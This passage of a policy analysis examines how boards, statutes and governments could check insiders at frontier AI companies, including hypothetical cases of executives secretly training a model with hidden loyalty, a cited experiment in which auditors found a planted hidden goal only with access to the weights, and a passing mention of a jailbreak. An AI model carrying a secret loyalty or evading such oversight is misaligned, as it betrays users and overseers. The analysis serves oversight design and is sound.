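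The conditions also make it easier for somebody outside the company to intervene. The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, and senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. Delaware's attorney general legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", and could therefore sue the nonprofit's directors for abandoning the mission. Shareholders would find it much harder to enforce the company's own public mission, because Delaware law requires them to hold at least 2% of a private company's shares between them, which was worth about $10 billion at OpenAI's valuation of about $500 billion at the time.

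None of the conditions mentions internal use or misuse by executives. In the hidden-loyalty case, the safety committee could block the release if it learned of the loyalty in time. The private-use case involves no release, but the committee also oversees safety and security practices during development and can require "mitigation measures". It could arguably order the company to end the team's unrestricted access, but it would first have to find out about the team. Kolter is entitled to the safety information that the company's board receives, but a chief executive can heavily influence what a board receives.

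Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the directors, and its share of the board has grown in stages. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. But a sufficiently large majority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, under "failsafe" provisions that Anthropic described in 2023.

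Founders control most of the other large American developers.

| Developer | Who can choose most of the directors | Main weakness against an insider |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | Most of its members may also be directors of the company they supervise |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees act mainly through directors, and a large majority of shareholders can change the trust |
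| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who is also chief executive | Zuckerberg can replace directors who oppose him |
| Alphabet | The founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | The board can dismiss the chief executive but cannot restrain the founders for long |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, its owner since February 2026 | Musk can replace directors who oppose him |

US stock exchanges normally require most of a company's directors to be independent, but they exempt companies in which one person or group holds more than half the votes. A founder with that majority can therefore keep a board of employees and friends, although the audit committee's members must still be independent.

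### What a statute could require of boards

Directors cannot check a chief executive they depend on for information. A statute could require a committee of at least three independent directors with its own technical staff. The committee might hire five engineers, who could read the training logs and test any internal model without asking management. The chief executive could not dismiss them or cut their budget. If each cost $1 million a year, the total would be 1% of revenue for a company just large enough to count as a large frontier developer, and 0.025% for one with revenue of $20 billion. In the hidden-loyalty case, the engineers could check whether the model due for release matched the recorded training runs.

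*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that NASA already does something similar for software whose failure could kill astronauts. A separate team with its own managers and budget checks the software.

A company also needs somebody with the authority to act between board meetings. The statute could create a security officer who reports to the independent directors and whom the chief executive cannot dismiss alone. US mutual funds have had a comparable post since 2004. A fund can hire, pay or remove its chief compliance officer only with the approval of a majority of its independent directors. The officer meets those directors without management at least once a year. The law bars the fund's managers from coercing or misleading the officer.

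At an AI company, the officer could suspend anyone's access to the weights, including the chief executive's, for up to 72 hours while the committee met. In the private-use case, the officer would see which accounts were exempt from monitoring and could shut them off. The power should cover only suspending access, because an officer who could also grant it would be another insider threat.

Personal certification would put pressure on the people who carry out a scheme as well as those who order it. Executives who certify financial reports under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must confirm that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving management, however small. An AI version could require similar disclosures to the independent directors. Many public companies also ask lower-ranking managers to sign statements that support the chief executive's. If an AI statute required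 such statements from everyone who led a training run, at least one of the two engineers in the hidden-loyalty case would have to refuse or sign a false statement.

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes two bodies to oversee models that stay inside the company. An Internal Deployment Team would monitor their use, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would supervise decisions about them. Together they would enforce the company's safety policy and its rules on who may use which model. Apollo worried about both undetected accumulation of power and models escaping control, so the proposal suits cases where insiders use a model privately. But Apollo wrote it for companies, and a legislature that adopted it would have to decide who appoints the overseers. A chief executive who chose them could probably get a private team approved. If the independent directors chose most of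 them, the executive would have to deceive or bypass the overseers.

### Naming the person who can refuse

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it approaches "internal governance practices" that ensure staff carry out its framework. A company could comply by writing that a committee of senior leaders reviews major risks, without saying who appoints the committee, whether it can overrule the chief executive, or whether it has ever done so.

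In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues called for much more specific disclosures. Each company would publish a governance map showing who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, who can override that person, and which body must be told about the override. The company would have to name people and give dates and numbers that others could check. It would also have to show that someone had used or tested the power to stop, or admit that nobody had.

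A company would also keep a register of important decisions and make each entry before acting. The entry would record who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether the company could still reverse the decision. The public would see a summary, and an independent supervisor would see the full register, including the names of those who objected. The register would also list every AI agent, each with a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

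A chief executive is unlikely to register a secret loyalty, but the agents that did the work would need a recorded owner and purpose, and a false entry might not match the logs. In the private-use case, the executive might write "competitive research" as the purpose of agents that were searching a regulator's past. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the map shows where to apply pressure. An ambitious executive could use it to see exactly whom to win over or replace. Three of the four also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may stand to benefit from the idea.

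Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to first publish this information voluntarily, and then sign contracts that give an outside supervisor the power to stop certain actions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that neither company has said who outside the company could stop anything. Their own list of actions that the supervisor could stop covers very large training runs, releases of highly capable models, and agents working outside a closed test environment. This leaves a gap, because retraining an existing model to favour one person might need too little computing to count as a very large training run, and the supervisor could then block the result only at release.

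They accept that a company could withdraw from a contract when it mattered most, and that lasting oversight will need legislation.

### Captured boards and the reach of state law

Boards are often too close to the people they supervise. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control of the company "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit also received a stake of about 26% in the company, worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. If halting a model reduced the company's value by 10%, the nonprofit would lose $13 billion on paper.

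Giving such a board more powers would not make it use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss bank regulator, which had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. A statute could make inaction harder to hide by requiring the board's technical staff to send serious findings to the outside auditor and the board at the same time. Directors who did nothing would know that the auditor had the same evidence, and a shareholder could use that evidence to prove that they had consciously ignored a warning.

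A separate staff is also the best answer to the complaint that directors do not understand AI. Allen wrote in *Caremark* that directors cannot know every detail of a large company. An AI developer's directors do not need to read training code if they employ people who can.

Companies would also object that corporate law belongs to the states, and in particular to the state of incorporation, whose law usually governs relations among directors, officers and shareholders. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply California's voting rules to a Delaware company. A California law that dictated who could sit on OpenAI's board would probably face a similar challenge. California has a stronger legal case when it regulates conduct, for example by requiring two people to approve the removal of a model's safeguards.

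Congress can override state corporate law, as it did when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required independent audit committees. The case for leaving governance to the states is that Delaware's judges know the subject well and can adapt directors' duties to new facts, as they did for Blue Bell and McDonald's. But companies can choose which state's corporate law governs them. Musk moved SpaceX's incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down his pay package at Tesla. Since 2025, Texas has let many companies bar shareholders from suing on the company's behalf unless they own a minimum stake, which the company can set as high as 3%. At a company worth $500 billion, the minimum could be $15 billion in shares.

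A federal statute could leave directors' ordinary duties to the states and set a few conditions for training frontier models, such as an independent committee with its own staff and a protected security officer. It would have to protect the committee and the officer from controlling shareholders as well as from the chief executive. Fixed terms would help if a founder could remove a committee member or the officer early only by proving misconduct to a court. The founder in the open-direction case could still choose the model's politics, but could not dismiss the people checking for secret changes to the model.

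## The danger of giving governments control over the companies' models

Protecting a company's independent directors from its founder requires a government willing to enforce the rules, and officials may want the models for themselves. The objection to rules against insiders has three premises:

1. The rules work only if a supervisor outside the company has access to its models and power over the company.
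2. Officials could use that access and power to make the models or the companies loyal to themselves.
3. The rules would therefore only move the danger from the company to the state, which also has police, prosecutors and an army.

### How much power a supervisor needs

An official who can only read a company's logs learns its secrets but cannot change its models. One who can shut a model down can demand something in return for leaving it on. The most dangerous power is telling a company how to train its model, because the official could then directly ask the company to make the model loyal to them.

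Rules against insiders mostly require officials to inspect records and punish violations. Two employees can approve a training run with no official present, and a regulator who holds only the latest code from a tamper-evident log cannot read any of its entries. None of these rules requires an official to decide how a model should behave. A power to shut models down is harder to leave out, because if a secretly loyal model were attacking a power grid and the board had lost control of the company, somebody outside the company would have to stop the model within hours.

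### The order against Anthropic's models

In 2026 the US government showed how much pressure it could put on AI companies without any AI statute. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to keep all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

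The government cited national security. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5. RANE also reported that the White House worried about China getting access. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written explanation. According to Fortune (2026), the company also objected that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new models.

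The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the order. In a post that Fortune quoted, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Alignment could just mean keeping the model away from foreign rivals. It could also mean making the model favour the government of the day, but there is no public evidence that officials asked for that.

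### GPT-5.6 and the charge of licensing

On 26 June, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It also told the government who they were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, which followed a day later.

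*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning policy institute Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The administration now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it, although Congress never gave it that role. An executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the order against Anthropic showed other companies what might happen if they refused a request. In August, the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but did not publish it.

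The government can reply that OpenAI agreed to the request, and that Mythos's hacking abilities justified caution. The June executive order set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test how well new models can attack computers. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict models, but it objects to the secrecy and the lack of legal limits. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, similarly argues that even if the order was justified, officials had to improvise with powers not designed for AI, and the company got no due process.

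These steps resemble licensing more in effect than in form, because a normal licensing agency publishes its criteria and gives reasons that an applicant can challenge. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

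Both episodes concerned access and timing, so they are evidence of leverage but not of a demand for loyalty. Outsiders would struggle, though, to detect a condition that a government secretly attached to a model's release. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election as a "trusted partner" while refusing the Democrats. That would resemble the private-use case, except that a political party would be using the model instead of the executive's team.

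### Who would look for loyalty to the president

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, argues that executive agencies have a conflict of interest when they check models for secret loyalties. The agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but little reason to look for loyalty to their own superiors. All the institutions now able to evaluate frontier models belong to the executive branch and keep their findings classified.

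The executive branch can reward or hurt the companies it evaluates. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four frontier developers. Other agencies decide on export licences for chips, enforce competition law and approve products for government use. Officials may never have to ask for anything, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what its officials want.

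The commentary's main precedent comes from the other party. During the pandemic, Biden White House officials pressed social media companies to remove posts they considered misinformation. Two lower courts found this was probably unconstitutional coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs had not shown they had the right to sue, so it did not decide whether the pressure was legal.

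The foundation argues that officials would have a motive and an opportunity to tamper with models, but it does not identify a known case. Elections weaken the motive somewhat, since a new administration would want to find any model loyal to its predecessor. But that check may come years late, and a sufficiently useful model might help the incumbent avoid losing the election.

The foundation wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use and report to Congress. It would need deep access to those models. In one experiment the commentary describes, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors found it only when they had the model's weights and training data, and a team limited to questioning the model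 failed.

GAO could report a loyalty but probably could not order a company to remove it. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that because Congress can remove the head of GAO, that official may not exercise executive power. An evaluator in an executive agency would be vulnerable to the president. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security disbanded the Cyber Safety Review Board, which no statute had established, while the board was investigating Chinese hacking of US telephone companies.

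### The same rules would hinder officials

An official who wants a secretly loyal model needs engineers to train it, so rules that require approvals and logs and protect whistleblowers would make the scheme harder to hide, just as they would if the chief executive were the beneficiary. Suppose the beneficiary in the hidden-loyalty case is a cabinet secretary who has promised the chief executive a contract. Without those rules, the secretary would have to win over only the chief executive and whoever did the work.

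The objection does not hold for most of the rules, because the government already has leverage over the companies, and removing their internal checks would make that leverage easier to use. It does hold for a rule that gives one official sole custody of the records or an unreviewable power to switch models off.

The danger also applies to the exemption for lawful federal activity, which the state laws contain and the FRONTIER Act copies. If White House aides obtained an unmonitored model to compile files on political opponents, the company would not have to plan for it as long as the work was lawful. States have little power to regulate federal operations anyway, but a narrower exemption could require the company to tell an outside auditor that it had given an agency an unmonitored model, without revealing what the agency did with it.

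### Emergency orders in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act would replace improvised shutdowns with a defined procedure. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a catastrophic risk that is present or impending, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as in the state laws. The procedure has five steps:

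1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
2. The company has 10 days to request a hearing inside the department. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
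4. The Secretary may replace it with a 90-day final order based on a written finding, and may renew that order repeatedly with a new finding each time.
5. The company may challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

Under the bill, courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. Anthropic's models were offline for 19 days, and a similar shutdown under the bill could begin and end before any judge considered whether the danger was real. Congress would get a copy of the provisional order within three days, but the Secretary would not have to publish one that lapsed.

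The bill would also prevent every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue an official who tried. This limit is valuable, but whether it applies depends on the reason the official gives. When Commerce withdrew its controls on Anthropic, it referred to "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export law, that means the risk of technology reaching people who should not have it. Officials who gave that reason again could argue that the limit did not apply to them.

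The emergency power could be used against some insiders. An order can restrict use by "particular persons", so the Secretary could cut off the executive's team in the private-use case and leave the model running for everyone else. An executive who wilfully directed a violation could go to prison for up to ten years, while the state AI laws would penalise only the company. But the Secretary could cut off the team only if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, and compiling a file on a regulator does not pose one. The "particular persons" wording might also let a hostile Secretary cut off a safety team that had embarrassed the administration, if the Secretary could make a plausible finding of danger.

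Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to build shutdown mechanisms and keep records of incidents, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The bill would initially cover companies that earn at least $500 million from AI, and models that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop.

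Those harm thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's. But the bill is poorly suited to insider misuse, because a model that attacks a competitor exactly as an executive ordered has arguably done nothing unintended. The two bills could also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would make Commerce the only department able to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Dividing the power

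Congress could divide supervision so that no single official could inspect a company, shut down its models and keep both actions secret. Each safeguard would make supervision somewhat slower or less secret.

| Safeguard | How it restrains officials | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general receive federal reports | They can act if federal officials ignore a violation | More offices hold secrets that spies would want |
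| A judge reviews each shutdown within days | Officials must justify it to someone they cannot dismiss | Staff prepare a court case during an emergency |
| An evaluator for Congress tests models | It has reason to look for loyalty to the president | Another team needs access to the weights |
| Independent auditors hold copies of the logs | Officials cannot quietly destroy evidence | Thieves have another target |
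| Orders expire quickly | Officials must keep making their case | A dangerous model may return too soon |
| Companies disclose government requests | A secret demand becomes known | Disclosure may reveal a flaw before anyone fixes it |

The FRONTIER Act includes weak versions of several of these. State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue developers. But if the US attorney general sued first, no state could sue the same company over the same violations until that case ended. If a state sued first, a later federal lawsuit would pause the state's case. An administration that wanted to protect a cooperative company could file a feeble lawsuit and let it drag on. Congress could fix this by letting the states proceed if the federal case stalled.

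The bill's independent verifiers also depend on the Commerce Department for their licences. A verifier that suspected a model was loyal to the president would send its report to a department the president controls, although state attorneys general who had opted in would also receive it.

Surveillance law has a better procedure for court review. In an emergency, the US attorney general can authorise national-security surveillance without a court order, but must apply to a judge within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let the Secretary stop a model immediately and would cut the wait for a judge from as much as 45 days to about a week. Judges might defer heavily to officials on technical questions, but the officials would at least have to put their reasons in writing.

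Disclosure of government requests is probably the least burdensome safeguard against a demand for loyalty. OpenAI chose to reveal the request about GPT-5.6, but another company might not have. A statute could make companies record every official request to change a model's training, limit its users or delay its release. They would send the record to an outside auditor and a congressional committee within a week, and publish it after 90 days unless a judge extended the secrecy. A company could disclose that officials had asked for a delay without describing the flaw that worried them. The duty would have to cover informal requests too, because an official seeking loyalty would be unlikely to ask for it in a formal letter.

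### The First Amendment and compelled disclosure

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can fairly easily require a business to include factual, uncontroversial information in its advertising. Courts are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject.

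Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California illustrate the difficulty. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court found that California probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about a law requiring online businesses to assess how their services might harm children, even though the businesses would have given those assessments to the state confidentially.

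A developer could use these cases against a duty to publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would reply that a description of security practices is factual, and that preventing mass casualties is a stronger reason for disclosure than monitoring how online speech is moderated. The duties most useful against insiders are also the easiest to defend. A list of who has unmonitored access, or a record of who approved a training run, contains only facts. A rule requiring two people to approve a change to the weights mainly regulates conduct. A rule about which political views a model may express would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge, which is another reason to leave the founder in the open-direction case alone.

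The amendment also protects companies from officials. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a regulator may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech. An AI company ordered to make its model praise the president would have a strong case. But it might not sue if it needed government contracts, and *Murthy* suggests that users would have trouble suing in its place.

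### Federal preemption of state law

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. A president cannot preempt state law just by announcing a policy. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as invalid where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no such power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

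Political pressure can stop a state law without a court ruling. A Utah bill on frontier AI died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported.

Congress has the clearest power to override state laws, and the effect on insider rules would depend on the wording. The override in the June draft of the Great American AI Act covered changes to a model's weights before release, so it would probably have overridden a state rule requiring two people to approve such changes. The FRONTIER Act's July text is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The approval rule would probably survive, as would general whistleblower and corporate law.

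The July text would address insider misuse better than the state laws do because it counts unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. A company that discovered the secret training in the hidden-loyalty case would have 72 hours to report it, although it could still argue that the chief executive had authorized the change.

The July text is weaker in other ways. Its ban on false statements covers only the reports that companies publish when they release a model, so it would not cover a lie about whether a company was following its safety framework. It has no whistleblower protections. Developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, but the bill sets no matching delay before states lose their powers, so for several months neither level of government might be able to enforce a framework.

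Bullock makes the best case for a federal system. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for its audits, and auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees may compete to be lenient. Commerce has far more experience writing and enforcing complicated rules, and expertise takes years to build. But Bullock opposed the June draft because it overrode too many state laws. The danger of misuse by officials is another reason to keep those laws, because a state attorney general does not answer to the president.

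Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would spare stronger state laws, so somebody would have to decide which laws are stronger, and the answer will not always be obvious. Illinois can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeated violation, while the July federal text allows $1 million for each day a violation continues. For a repeated violation, the federal maximum is higher only if the violation lasts more than three days.

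Trahan's office released a summary of the revision on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats will control the House from January 2027. As of early December 2026, Congress had not enacted either federal bill, and neither the task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling displacing the three state laws.
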